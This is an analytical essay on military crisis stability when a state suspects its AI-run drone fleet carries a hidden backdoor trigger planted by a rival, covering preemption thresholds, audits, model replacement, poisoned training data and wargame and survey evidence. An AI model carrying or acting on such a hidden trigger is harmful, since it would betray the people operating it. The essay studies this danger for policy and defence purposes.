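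A shared model adds another reason for caution, because a strike by drones that all run the same model either works or fails completely. Fearon notes that when military technology makes both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care most about survival find war less attractive and have more room to settle.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) presents two rival hypotheses, that uncertainty about technology leads states to preempt and that it leads them to hold back. In the model used here, either can be right, depending on s. Knowing how long the trigger takes to work would help the leader in the strait, because a higher or lower estimate of q alone cannot show whether to use the forces early or hold back.

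### Warnings and standing orders

Roughly the same thresholds apply to launch on warning, where the probability of attack jumps because a sensor has reported one. Suppose the rival attacks on 100 of 2,000 tense nights. The owner's sensors report 95 of those attacks and raise false alarms on 38, or 2 percent, of the 1,900 quiet nights. A report is then correct 95 times in 133, or 71 percent of the time. A leader with full confidence in the force would have a threshold of 75 percent and would wait. A leader who thought the force would still work today but had a 50 percent chance of being compromised would have a threshold of 67 percent and would fire. In reality, both thresholds should be somewhat higher, because firing after the enemy has launched prevents less damage than striking beforehand.

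But the sensors may run on suspect models too. If the owner thinks the rival could plant false alarms, and so doubles its estimate of how often they occur, the chance that a warning is correct falls to 95 in 171, or 56 percent, and the leader should wait after all. Suspicion of the whole system makes the owner willing to act at a lower probability of attack, but it also lowers the probability that any warning is correct. Suspicion therefore makes launch on warning more tempting mainly when the owner distrusts its weapons but still trusts its sensors.

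Pre-delegation appeals even to leaders who are far from wanting to strike. If an owner puts the chance of attack at 30 percent and the chance of compromise at 50 percent, its expected loss from waiting is 27 (30 percent of the 90 it expects to lose if attacked). Standing orders that let local commanders use the force before it fails would bring the loss from an attack back to 80 and the expected loss to 24. If an accidental war would also mean a loss of 80, the owner gains from these orders as long as they add less than about 5 percentage points to the chance of one. Many governments might persuade themselves that they could stay below that figure. Schneider and colleagues note that such orders may also ease the pressure to preempt.

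Whether pre-delegation helps depends on when the orders allow a unit to fire. It lets the unit act if it loses contact with headquarters, but a colonel's authority over drones is no use if they won't start. Orders that allow firing at the first sign of trouble may get around this, but then a false sign can start the war.

### Repair, standing down and concession

Ellsberg's Wait stands for the best alternative to striking, and an owner with suspect forces has several. One is to take units out of action for repair, which leaves them as exposed as a disabled force until the repair is finished, and fully able to fight afterwards. At a 50 percent suspicion, if a quarter of the total danger of attack falls during the repair, the average loss from being struck is 85 instead of 90, and the critical risk rises from 67 to 71 percent. Repair helps whenever the share of the danger that falls in the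 repair period is smaller than the chance of compromise, a condition that is easy to meet early in a slow crisis. If replacing the model takes weeks and the rival may move tonight, nearly all the danger falls in the repair period, and repair makes matters worse.

Standing down makes sense mainly for a force that the rival might turn. At a 50 percent suspicion, the expected loss from being struck is 110 if the force stays active and 100 if the owner has locked it away. Standing down is worthwhile once the chance of compromise passes one-third. The option also raises the critical risk for a force that would work today from 55 to 60 percent, so leaving it out overstates the pull toward striking with a force that may be turned. But the rival may notice, and if standing down raised the chance of attack by more than a tenth, say from 50 percent to more than 55, the owner would do better to keep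 the force active. A trusted reserve would ease this choice because it would reduce the harm from losing the suspect part.

In the model, any concession that ends the crisis with a loss below 60 is better than striking. A leader who thinks an attack is 70 percent likely, and who sees a 50 percent chance that a force that works today is compromised, faces an expected loss of 63 from waiting and 60 from striking. Giving up fishing rights and a radar station, a loss of 30, would be better than either if it ended the crisis. But the rival would still have the trigger afterwards and could demand more, which is an instance of the problem Fearon identified.

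The two sides may also be unable to agree on a settlement. Lindsay argues that secret cyber operations against nuclear command can narrow or eliminate the range of possible settlements, because one side knows something about the balance of power that the other does not. A state that has secretly disabled its rival's drones will demand more than the rival will offer if the rival only half believes the drones are useless. The saboteur cannot prove they are without revealing what to repair. Fearon describes a similar problem before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in northeast Asia, but explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning, and Russia went on believing that Japan would not dare attack.

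A state may also have to make concessions against its will if a compromised force leaves it unable to resist demands. Waiting can then bring losses even if no attack comes. Suppose peace would mean a loss of 40 if the force is compromised, which averages 20 at a 50 percent suspicion. For a force that works today, subtracting 20 from both the loss for early use and the loss for being attacked lowers the critical risk from 67 percent to 40 ÷ 70, or 57 percent. This is a larger drop than the one from 75 to 67 percent caused by the fear of fighting with broken weapons.

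The model's largest omission is that the rival's likelihood of attacking may depend on whether it has planted a working trigger, since a rival that has one has its own reasons to hurry. Suppose the rival is certain to attack if the force is compromised and 30 percent likely to if it is not. With even odds of compromise, the average chance of attack is 65 percent, just under the 67 percent threshold for striking. But the attacks are now more likely when the owner is least able to meet them, so the expected loss from waiting is 62, not the 58.5 that the simple model gives. Striking, with a loss of 60, is now the better choice, but an owner who treats the two probabilities as separate will underestimate the danger and wait.

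All of these calculations assume that the crisis is already under way. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models a first-strike incentive that depends on the other side's ability to retaliate, and finds that such instability greatly reduces the probability of conventional war. Rivals who know that a fight could get out of control have more reason to avoid one. Widespread doubt about AI forces might have a similar effect in peacetime, but it would help a state less if it discovered the problem several days into a standoff.

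### Use it or lose it

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, gave an early public account of the use-or-lose problem in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985). He observed that an enemy could destroy missiles in their silos or capture battlefield weapons, so some leaders might feel they had to decide quickly on "spotty information". The command system was also vulnerable. The president's airborne command post was safe once in the air, but a missile launched from a submarine off the coast could reach its base within ten minutes, and the crew needed several of those minutes to take off. In 1987 Carter went further and warned that command systems might become so fearful of their own vulnerability that they "take seriously the need to strike first" (quoted in Schneider and colleagues).

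The argument for early use is stronger than the slogan "use it or lose it" suggests, because the state could lose its ability to use any weapon at all, along with whatever had been deterring the enemy. The fear also comes from the state's own experts, whose job is to find weaknesses, and a series of alarming studies can persuade an organisation that waiting means defeat. AI forces fit the argument well in some respects, since one trigger could affect every unit that shares a model and no test can rule out such a trigger. If the state also believes that war is coming, that its drones work now but may not tomorrow, and that it has nothing else to fight with, every factor in its decision favours striking.

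The main argument against early use is that the risk of losing a weapon doesn't justify starting a war the state would lose. A weapon is valuable because it prevents attacks and wins battles, and using it to avoid wasting it starts the war it was meant to deter. If the chance of attack is 10 percent, a 50 percent suspicion of compromise raises the expected loss of waiting from 8 to 9, while striking still means a loss of at least 60. The suspicion is therefore almost irrelevant to whether the state should start a war, though it is a serious problem for the defence ministry.

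The case against early use is close to decisive for nuclear forces because, as Powell notes, even a successful first strike cannot protect a state from devastating retaliation. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the political scientist Richard Betts thought preventive war between the superpowers very unlikely because it might well be suicidal, and he could imagine an American preemptive attack only in narrow circumstances. The fear of losing the ability to retaliate was probably exaggerated too. According to the Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, the most credible assessment in the mid-1980s was that the United States could still have retaliated massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently. Carter had noted that missile submarines did not need fast communications or reliable warning to do their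 job.

A leader who strikes early also can't count on the war going as planned. Carter described a hypothetical sequence of events in which a limited attack leads to a limited reply and then to a ceasefire. If each step had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the intended ending had only a 43 percent chance of happening. In wargames Schneider and colleagues ran on this question, fear of cyber vulnerability created no immediate incentive for nuclear preemption.

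The reply is somewhat weaker when the weapons are conventional, because it assumes a war that the state would lose. A state may expect to win a drone war over a strait tonight but lose it next week, and the enemy's retaliation would not destroy its cities. If the loss from striking first is only 30 and the other numbers stay the same, the critical risk is 38 percent without suspicion and 33 percent with 50 percent suspicion and a force that works today. Many leaders in a serious crisis would put the chance of attack that high. Bracken and Shubik (1993), in *Crisis stability games*, found the same sensitivity in richer models, whose solutions switched from waiting to preemption as they changed the structure of the game and the values of the outcomes. Against a nuclear-armed rival, though, 30 is probably too low, because the loss from striking first must include the risk that a drone war becomes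 nuclear.

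## Why the planter may also act early

A rival that has planted a trigger also has a reason to act early, because the trigger works only until the owner finds it or replaces the model that carries it. Israel reportedly set off its booby-trapped pagers in Lebanon in 2024 sooner than planned because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover them. An owner that investigates its own forces may therefore change the chance that the rival attacks, which the owner assumed was fixed when it calculated the critical risk.

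### When to use a secret weapon

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when a state should use secret access to a rival's computers if using it may cause the state to lose it. The stakes are what the state would gain by using the access at a given time. The state knows today's stakes, but only how likely each level of stakes is in the future. Persistence (P) is the chance that the access will still work next year if the state doesn't use it now, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will if the state does.

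The state picks a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes, s, reach it. A low threshold means frequent use for small gains, while a high one risks losing the resource before it has done anything. The value of the resource, V, is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + w × S × V) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × w × P × V

G(T) is the average gain when the state uses the resource, and w is a discount for having to wait a year. The first half covers the years in which the state acts, and the second half the years in which it holds back. Solving for V gives:

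V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − w × P) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

In the paper's example, the roll of a die sets each year's stakes, w is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. With persistence at 0.9, the state does best by acting only on a roll of 3 or higher. It then acts on four rolls in six and gains an average of 4.5 each time, or 3 per year, so the resource is worth 3 ÷ (0.19 + 0.27), or about 6.5. Acting on every roll would make it worth only 5.9. If persistence falls to 0.4, the resource is worth 3.95 if the state still waits for a 3 and 4.27 if it acts on every roll, so the state should act even on a 1.

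A trigger that grounds a whole drone fleet has very little stealth, because the owner will look for the cause. Low stealth makes waiting more attractive, and so do stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous, as they are between states. With stealth at zero and stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the same equation gives a threshold of 16 when persistence is 0.9, 8 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.1. A planter would normally save such a trigger for a serious war, but an audit that threatened to remove it could make the planter much less willing to wait.

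The paper's historical cases are suggestive at best. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have found. Its makers used it promptly, but the high stakes would have been reason enough to do so. China's halt to rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, is more worrying. China controlled 97 percent of world exports and could probably have kept that share for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but it then joined the United States and others in investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important. If they are right, a planter might act early even when, according to the model, it should wait.

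### How long a trigger lasts

In 2014 a secret software flaw seemed likely to stay secret, because over three years other people had rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two popular browsers. AI has since made the search much faster. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Repair has not kept pace, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, so a flaw may stay usable for some time after its discovery. A 2026 forum post, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, discusses whether this will push agencies to use their secret exploits while they can, but says the best opportunities may be valuable enough to justify waiting.

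Hidden triggers in AI models are harder to find than most software flaws, and replacing models may remove more of them than detection does. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion", as quoted in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). A trigger present in only one version of a planning tool might then last a few months. A drone's vision model will probably be replaced less often.

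But a trigger can outlive its model if engineers reuse the poisoned data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that good labelled data is scarce and that militaries may have to train on openly available data, which could contain backdoors. The planter still can't be sure that the next model will learn the same trigger, so it has some reason to use the trigger on the current one.

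### Why the planter cannot simply threaten

A planter that wants concessions and not a war would find it difficult to announce what it can do. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) explain why in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square because knowing about a missile does little to help anyone stop it. But proving that it can disable a computer system would show the target what to repair, and a vague threat would look like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and it makes such operations "better for winning than warning".

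The United States seems to have faced this choice in the early 1980s with Canopy Wing, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet command systems. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) think Washington kept it secret because the Soviets could have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a hypothetical solution in which generals inspect each other's weapons, negotiate the outcome of the war and then forget what they saw, which real generals could not do.

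Because the trigger is secret, the owner overestimates its own strength when it bargains. Suppose each side would again lose the equivalent of 15 percent of what is in dispute by fighting, and the owner thinks it has an even chance of winning. It will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 35 percent (50 − 15). The planter knows that the trigger cuts the owner's real chance to 10 percent. It expects 75 percent from a war (90 − 15), so it will not leave the owner more than 25 percent, and no division satisfies both.

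Suspicion can help here, because an owner that knows it may be weak has a reason to compromise. An owner that saw a 50 percent chance of a trigger would put its chance of winning at 30 percent and settle for 15 percent of the prize. Both sides would then accept any split that gave the owner between 15 and 25 percent. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that an owner that discovers an intrusion may feel pressure to use its forces before losing them, but they consider an undiscovered intrusion the more insidious danger.

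The commitment problem is probably less severe for AI triggers than for ordinary hacking. Gartzke and Lindsay make an exception for implants that the target cannot remove in time, and replacing a fleet's model could take weeks. A planter could ground one squadron as proof and threaten the rest, although the demonstration might show the owner which signal to block. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more willing to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A planter with several triggers fits both conditions. Its leverage would still end once the owner repaired the fleet, and the owner could then go back on its concessions.

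A planter may instead try to look weaker than it is. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) starts from China's entry into the Korean War, when China hid more than 300,000 troops in North Korea and the American-led command thought there were about 70,000. By hiding them, China gave up the chance to deter the American advance. In Slantchev's model, a strong state sometimes makes the same small demands as a weak one, because an alarmed opponent would arm. A planter that fears an audit has the same incentive, so an owner can't take modest demands as a sign that its drones are sound.

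### The loop between audit and firing

Axelrod and Iliev modelled only the attacker and left the interaction between two sides for later research. Adding the owner's decision produces a loop. The owner suspects a trigger and orders an audit. The planter hears of the audit from a spy, or sees drones returning to their hangars, and expects the trigger to last less time, which makes firing now more attractive. The owner can foresee this, so it considers an attack more likely and puts its remaining forces on alert. To the planter, the alert looks much like preparation for a first strike, which gives it another reason to fire.

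How far the loop runs depends on the planter's losses in each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planter loses 40 if it starts the war with a working trigger, 50 if war comes later and the trigger still works, 80 if war comes after the audit has removed the trigger, and nothing if there is peace. If the trigger has a 90 percent chance of surviving the audit, the planter would lose 53 on average in a later war. It should start the war only if it thinks the chance of a later war is above 40 ÷ 53, or about 75 percent. If the trigger's chance of survival is only 40 percent, the planter's average loss in a later war rises to 68, and its threshold drops to about 59 percent.

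The owner does not know how likely the planter thinks war is. Suppose the planter's estimate could be anything from 40 to 90 percent, with every value equally likely. Before the audit, 29 percent of that range lies above the planter's threshold for attacking, and afterwards 62 percent does. If the owner is certain that the trigger exists, ordering the audit therefore more than doubles the chance of attack. It also raises that chance above the owner's own critical risk, which is 60 percent for a force that is certainly compromised but still works today.

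An owner with a 50 percent suspicion is much safer. If a rival without a trigger would not attack, the owner's estimate rises from 15 to 31 percent, well below its critical risk of 67 percent. Even if its alert adds ten points to the planter's fear of war, the estimate reaches 41 percent. In this example, the loop leads the owner to strike first only when it is close to certain.

The case against "use it or lose it" applies to the planter too. If a planter puts the chance of war at 20 percent, it expects to lose 40 by firing and about 14 by waiting, even with the audit under way. Lindsay describes a "cyber effectiveness window", in which an attacker hurries because the target's systems start to change once fighting begins. He says such haste might be rational under additional assumptions, but he considers nuclear escalation very unlikely by any of the routes he lists.

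### Where the loop breaks

A planter may doubt that its trigger will work, because it cannot rehearse on the owner's fleet and may not know how the owner has retrained the model since. If the trigger has an even chance of working, and the planter loses 80 in the war that follows a failure, it loses 60 on average by firing. Its threshold during the audit is then 81 percent, higher than the threshold before the audit for a planter that trusted its trigger. Overconfidence lowers the threshold, and Lindsay counts an attacker's false optimism among the ways a crisis could turn nuclear.

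Some planters will want the trigger only to limit the damage if war comes anyway. Lindsay expects a state that penetrates a rival's nuclear command to keep other forces in reserve in case the operation fails. For such a state, losing the trigger might raise the damage from a later war from 50 to only 55. The audit would then lower its threshold from 79 to 75 percent, and it could lose little by letting the trigger expire.

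For an audit to push the planter to act early, the planter must also notice it and expect it to succeed. Engineers can scan a stored copy of a model without moving any drones, so the planter may not notice, and a planter that knows how often audits miss triggers has little reason to hurry. Replacing the model is the measure most likely to solve the owner's problem, but also the most likely to provoke the planter. It could remove the trigger even if nobody has found it, and replacing the model across a whole fleet is hard to hide.

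If the owner finds the trigger and removes it, the planter can no longer use it. Gartzke and Lindsay still expect relations to deteriorate, since the owner now has evidence of hostile intent. But the owner can also trust its force again, which gives it a reason to wait. The wider record of cyber conflict is somewhat reassuring too, since Healey and Jervis (2020) find at least as much evidence that cyber capabilities reduce international crises as that they cause or intensify them. But that record includes no case of a trigger that could disable most of a state's forces at once.

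### When there is no planter

The owner's suspicion may be wrong. The rival then has no asset to lose, and an audit gives it no reason to attack. The owner cannot know this, so it raises its estimate from 15 to 31 percent as before, although the true chance has not changed. It may put forces on alert or loosen its rules for firing in response to a danger that does not exist.

The rival sees an alert that it did nothing to cause, and the owner will put little trust in its denials. It may conclude that the owner has invented the sabotage as a pretext, and begin to fear a first strike. This is the reciprocal fear that Schelling described, and it can push both sides toward early use even though the rival has planted nothing. The rival might also be tempted to pretend that it did sabotage the owner's forces. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a false alarm lets a state bluff for concessions it could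 not otherwise get, at the risk of frightening the target into using its forces.

If the owner can wait, its suspicion should fall as time passes without an attack. Suppose it puts the chance of compromise at 50 percent, and a real planter would have had a 62 percent chance of firing once the audit began. If nothing has happened, the owner's estimate should fall to a little over 25 percent. This inference is much weaker if the planter is holding its trigger as insurance, because such a planter would also have stayed quiet.

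## What players did in wargames, surveys and simulated crises

Leaders may respond to suspicion differently than a decision model predicts. Since no real crisis has tested this, researchers have put people in fictional crises and recorded their choices. In the game closest to the problem of suspect forces, Schneider and colleagues asked 580 players in 115 teams to run a country whose rival might be able to cut off its nuclear weapons. The threat was hacking rather than a poisoned AI model, but many players received much the same warning as the leader in the strait.

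### The game and its handouts

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional country, Our State. Players chose roles such as head of state, minister of defence and intelligence advisor. The neighbouring country, Other State, was equal in strength, and both had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, announces that it now rules the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades Our State and mobilizes its nuclear forces, and players learn that it is considering a preemptive nuclear attack. For each scenario, the team wrote a response plan, choosing from a list of 16 actions and explaining its aims. Each player then answered a survey.

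Every team also received one handout on whether it had an exploit, a secret way to cut off Other State's nuclear command, and another on whether its own nuclear command had a vulnerability. Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to have both, only an exploit, only a vulnerability, or neither. A team with an exploit was in a position like the planter's, and a team with a vulnerability was in a position like the owner's.

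Vulnerable teams read that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had a cyber attack that "cuts off Our State's ability to launch nuclear attacks". Other State thought the attack would probably work, the effect would last "for an undetermined amount of time", and it was unclear how to fix the problem. The exploit handout described an attack on Other State's weapons in nearly the same words.

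Schneider and colleagues deliberately made this threat a worst case because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change how states behave. If even this threat had little effect on players, a weaker one would presumably have less. Schneider and colleagues thought a real attack of this kind was unlikely unless a state had built a highly centralized command system with few backups. A drone fleet that runs on one shared model fits that description better than most nuclear arsenals do. Schneider (2026) argues that the structure of a network determines how well a cyber attack on it can work.

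The game tested whether uncertainty leads states to preempt or hold back. It also tested whether the danger comes from overconfidence, because a state that trusts its exploit too much will attack more readily.

### Who used nuclear weapons

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent of teams did, and all of them had an exploit.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
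|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Alerts followed a similar pattern. In the second scenario, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert, including almost 90 percent of the teams with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

These percentages are based on few teams. Each of the four groups had about 30 teams at most, and 97 of the 115 teams played the second scenario, so 21 percent is about five teams. The effect of the exploit is still probably real. About half of the teams had an exploit, and if it made no difference, the chance that every team that used nuclear weapons would be in that half is well under 1 percent.

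The evidence about vulnerability is weaker. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons, whether or not it had a vulnerability, so a vulnerability could not have reduced nuclear use among those teams. Among teams with an exploit, those that were also vulnerable used nuclear weapons about half as often. This suggests that vulnerability encouraged restraint, but the difference comes from comparing about three teams with about five and could easily be due to chance.

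The game also cannot rule out that a vulnerability occasionally pushes a government to strike. Just over 20 teams with only a vulnerability played the second scenario. If a quarter of governments in that position would use nuclear weapons, at least one of those teams would almost certainly have done so. If one in ten would, which is an alarming rate for nuclear weapons, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that no team used them.

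Vulnerability did contribute to a different kind of early attack. In the second scenario, 92 percent of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit, compared with 82 percent of teams with only an exploit. One team wrote that it had to assume its own command was compromised, and would therefore attack Other State's command to gain time. In the first scenario, vulnerability seems to have had the opposite effect: 45 percent of exploit-only teams used the exploit, and teams with both used it about half as often. A state that suspects its AI forces are compromised, and has planted triggers in its rival's AI forces, might similarly hold back early in a crisis and then set off those triggers once the fighting gets serious.

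Many of the teams that did not use their exploit in the first scenario said they were saving it for later. That fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which a state keeps a secret weapon until the stakes are high enough. Few teams kept waiting in the second scenario, when the stakes were high. In their plans, 43 teams explicitly described counterforce campaigns. Twenty relied on the exploit, 19 combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned such attacks without it.

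More than 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, although nothing in their briefing suggested that they had such a weapon or that it would work. The reason is unclear. Some players may have misread the rules, but Schneider and colleagues think people came to the game with exaggerated beliefs about cyber weapons. If they are right, a state that has planted a real exploit may also overrate it, which would make the state quicker to attack.

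### Doubt as a reason to wait

In surveys, about 60 percent of players whose teams had only a vulnerability said after the first scenario that it had restrained their nuclear use, and 48 percent said so after the second. Several explained that they doubted their weapons would launch. One thought the command system "might be compromised", and another did not expect to be able to use nuclear weapons at all because of Other State's exploit.

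No team cited fear about the vulnerability in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons. Only one team had a majority of players who said that the vulnerability had encouraged nuclear use, and that team also had an exploit.

In the decision model, s is the chance that a compromised force still works today, and the players' doubt corresponds to a low s. When s is low, suspicion raises the critical risk, so players who expected their launch orders to fail had good reason to wait.

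But the same handout could support the opposite conclusion. Players knew that Other State could cut off their weapons, but not whether it had already done so. A player who thought the weapons would work until Other State acted would have put s close to 1 and had a reason to hurry. The game never varied what players were told about this. A better test would tell half of the vulnerable teams that their weapons will work tonight but may not tomorrow, and the other half that their weapons may already be disabled. If the model is right, the first half should be quicker to strike. Until someone runs such a test, the finding of restraint applies best to leaders who doubt that their forces work now.

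The survey answers may also overstate how much the vulnerability mattered, because most players did not want to use nuclear weapons anyway. One called their use "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and one head of state reported being impeached by the rest of the team for pushing to use them. A player who would never have launched could still have cited the vulnerability afterwards as a reason for restraint, so the answers cannot show that players would have acted differently without it.

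Some players may have waited because they thought they could repair the damage. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch their command system, although their handout gave them no way to find or fix the flaw. Waiting looks much safer to a cabinet that expects a repair. The owner of a suspect drone fleet could make the same mistake if it expected an audit to clear its models within days. It might become more willing to strike once it learned that the repair would take months.

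In the 2026 Texas National Security Review interview *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider recalled that uncertainty confused players and slowed them down, while giving them cyber capabilities made them more confident. Schneider had expected uncertainty to be the main route to war.

### Dead hands and standing orders

Teams that did not want to strike first still had to worry about losing their ability to retaliate, and some turned to pre-delegation or automation. One team with only a vulnerability planned to emphasize "dead hand orders", which provide for retaliation even if the leadership is cut off. Another planned to bring its command system "to an autonomous level". A third wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if Other State attacked with nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

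In the first scenario, a team with both an exploit and a vulnerability made one of the most worrying plans. It gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under this plan, a cyber attack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war, as could an ordinary breakdown that a commander mistook for an attack.

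The team intended to tell Other State about these orders, and this was the best argument for them. Other State would gain much less from its exploit if cutting off the leadership failed to prevent retaliation, or even triggered it. Schneider and colleagues note that several plans used automation or pre-delegation as such a deterrent signal. But they consider these plans the more insidious effect of vulnerability, because the same players who held back from a first strike were willing to give up some control over their weapons.

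The argument is less convincing for AI forces, because it assumes that the weapons still work once headquarters loses contact with them. That assumption is plausible if the rival has attacked the command network, but not if the trigger is inside the drones.

It is also unclear how often suspicion leads to such orders. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams chose pre-delegation or automation, but neither their article nor its supplement gives a count by group. Teams without a vulnerability might have delegated authority too, for example to protect themselves while they attacked Other State's weapons. The plans are good evidence that people who distrust their command system readily think of delegation, but they don't show how much more common distrust makes it.

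A follow-on game that ran from 2021 to 2023 came closer to the case of a poisoned drone because it tested vulnerabilities inside the nuclear platforms. It also varied the structure of the early-warning network (Schneider, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*). The game's briefing (Hoover Institution, 2023) includes a plan that put nuclear forces on alert, gave launch authority to the commanders of individual platforms, and used cyber attacks on space systems tied into Other State's early warning. A state that responded to suspicion in this way would loosen its own control over its nuclear forces and make it harder for its rival to see what was happening.

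### From a cabinet game to AI forces

Random assignment is the main strength of these games, because it means the groups differed systematically only in what their handouts said. Rautenbach (2025) explains in *Play to prevent* that experimental wargames use simpler rules than traditional military games so that researchers can run them dozens or hundreds of times and trace the effect of one factor. Rautenbach also argues that players behave more like real decision makers than survey respondents do, because players compete and their choices have consequences.

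In the game by Schneider and colleagues, though, players' choices did not affect what happened next. There was no opposing team, and Other State invaded in the second scenario whatever players had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, and many at least imagined an opponent, writing plans of the form "if Other State does this, we will do that". But a team could not put its forces on alert, see the rival do the same and become more frightened as a result. Nor could a loop develop between an owner's audit and a planter's decision to fire. The game therefore probably understates the danger in a long crisis, where each side keeps reacting to the other.

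The players were volunteers who risked nothing. They included naval officers, diplomats and technical nuclear experts, and 56 percent described themselves as senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience. But only 16 percent had specific nuclear expertise, and 71 percent were American. A real cabinet would have days of intelligence briefings and officials with careers to protect, and it might be more cautious or more desperate than a team that meets for three hours.

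Because the two states were equal, the game can't show how a weaker state would respond if its suspect force were its only hope of resisting an invasion. Schneider and colleagues asked players what they would have done against a stronger or weaker opponent. Most said they would have made more conventional attacks against a stronger opponent, and fewer said so for a weaker one. In both cases, at least 40 percent of respondents said they would have used more cyber operations.

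The game's main limitation as evidence about AI forces is that the threat could only disable weapons. Players did not have to consider whether a missile might be turned against Our State or whether the rival had faked a warning on the screen. The game therefore provides no evidence on whether leaders who fear their forces have been turned against them become more cautious or more willing to strike with the forces they still trust.

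The restraint itself also carries over poorly to drones, because firing them at a naval base crosses no barrier comparable to the one around nuclear weapons. In the second scenario, 85 percent of teams launched air attacks and 78 percent maritime ones. Other State had already invaded, so these were not preemptive strikes, but the same cabinets that refused to use nuclear weapons used conventional ones freely. The players' reason for waiting should carry over better, because a commander who thinks the drones will fall into the sea has little reason to launch them, whatever they are carrying.

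The experiment did not include AI, and its last games took place in 2020, according to Schneider's archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomized games from early 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and different levels of AI capability had no observable effect on their strategy. This is some evidence that experienced officials don't panic merely because a rival's forces use AI. It applies less directly to a state that suspects sabotage of its own AI, because the players were uncertain about a rival's.

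Schneider has described how that second kind of uncertainty might feel. As a young officer in South Korea in the early 2000s, Schneider watched a screen for signs of a North Korean attack. A more experienced colleague knew which sensors tended to malfunction and at what time of day, so the crew could ignore one track and believe the rest. With today's many sensors, Schneider told the Texas National Security Review, the choice would be to believe everything or nothing. Schneider also worries that AI systems make people too confident in their outputs, so manipulated data could leave them certain of something false. Vulnerable players in the wargame knew they had a reason for doubt, whereas a state with compromised AI forces may see a clear warning of attack and not doubt it.

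### Automated threats in surveys

The teams that announced dead-hand orders were counting on Other State to believe them and back off. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested a similar assumption in three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against the invading force.

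Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The automated version combined launch on warning with pre-delegation to a machine. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin's order was real. In the automated version, they had also confirmed that the system was switched on.

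The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated system put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also less willing to defy the threat, with 20 percent strongly opposed to using missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported military action.

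Schwartz and Horowitz worried that their wording had made the contrast too stark, because it said outright that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. They removed that sentence and its counterpart about Putin for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants again found the automated threat more credible. They were also somewhat less willing to defy it, but this difference was small enough to be due to chance.

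The third experiment involved 117 members of parliament, each of whom considered both versions in random order. They put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at about 39 percent in both versions, but their support for defying the threat was about nine points lower when the system was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which they could not reason with, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them an easier excuse to offer voters for backing down.

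*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later commentary published in August, presents automated threats as more credible and more effective. Only the first sample clearly supports both claims. The second supports the claim about credibility, and the third supports the claim about effectiveness, so the case is suggestive but uneven.

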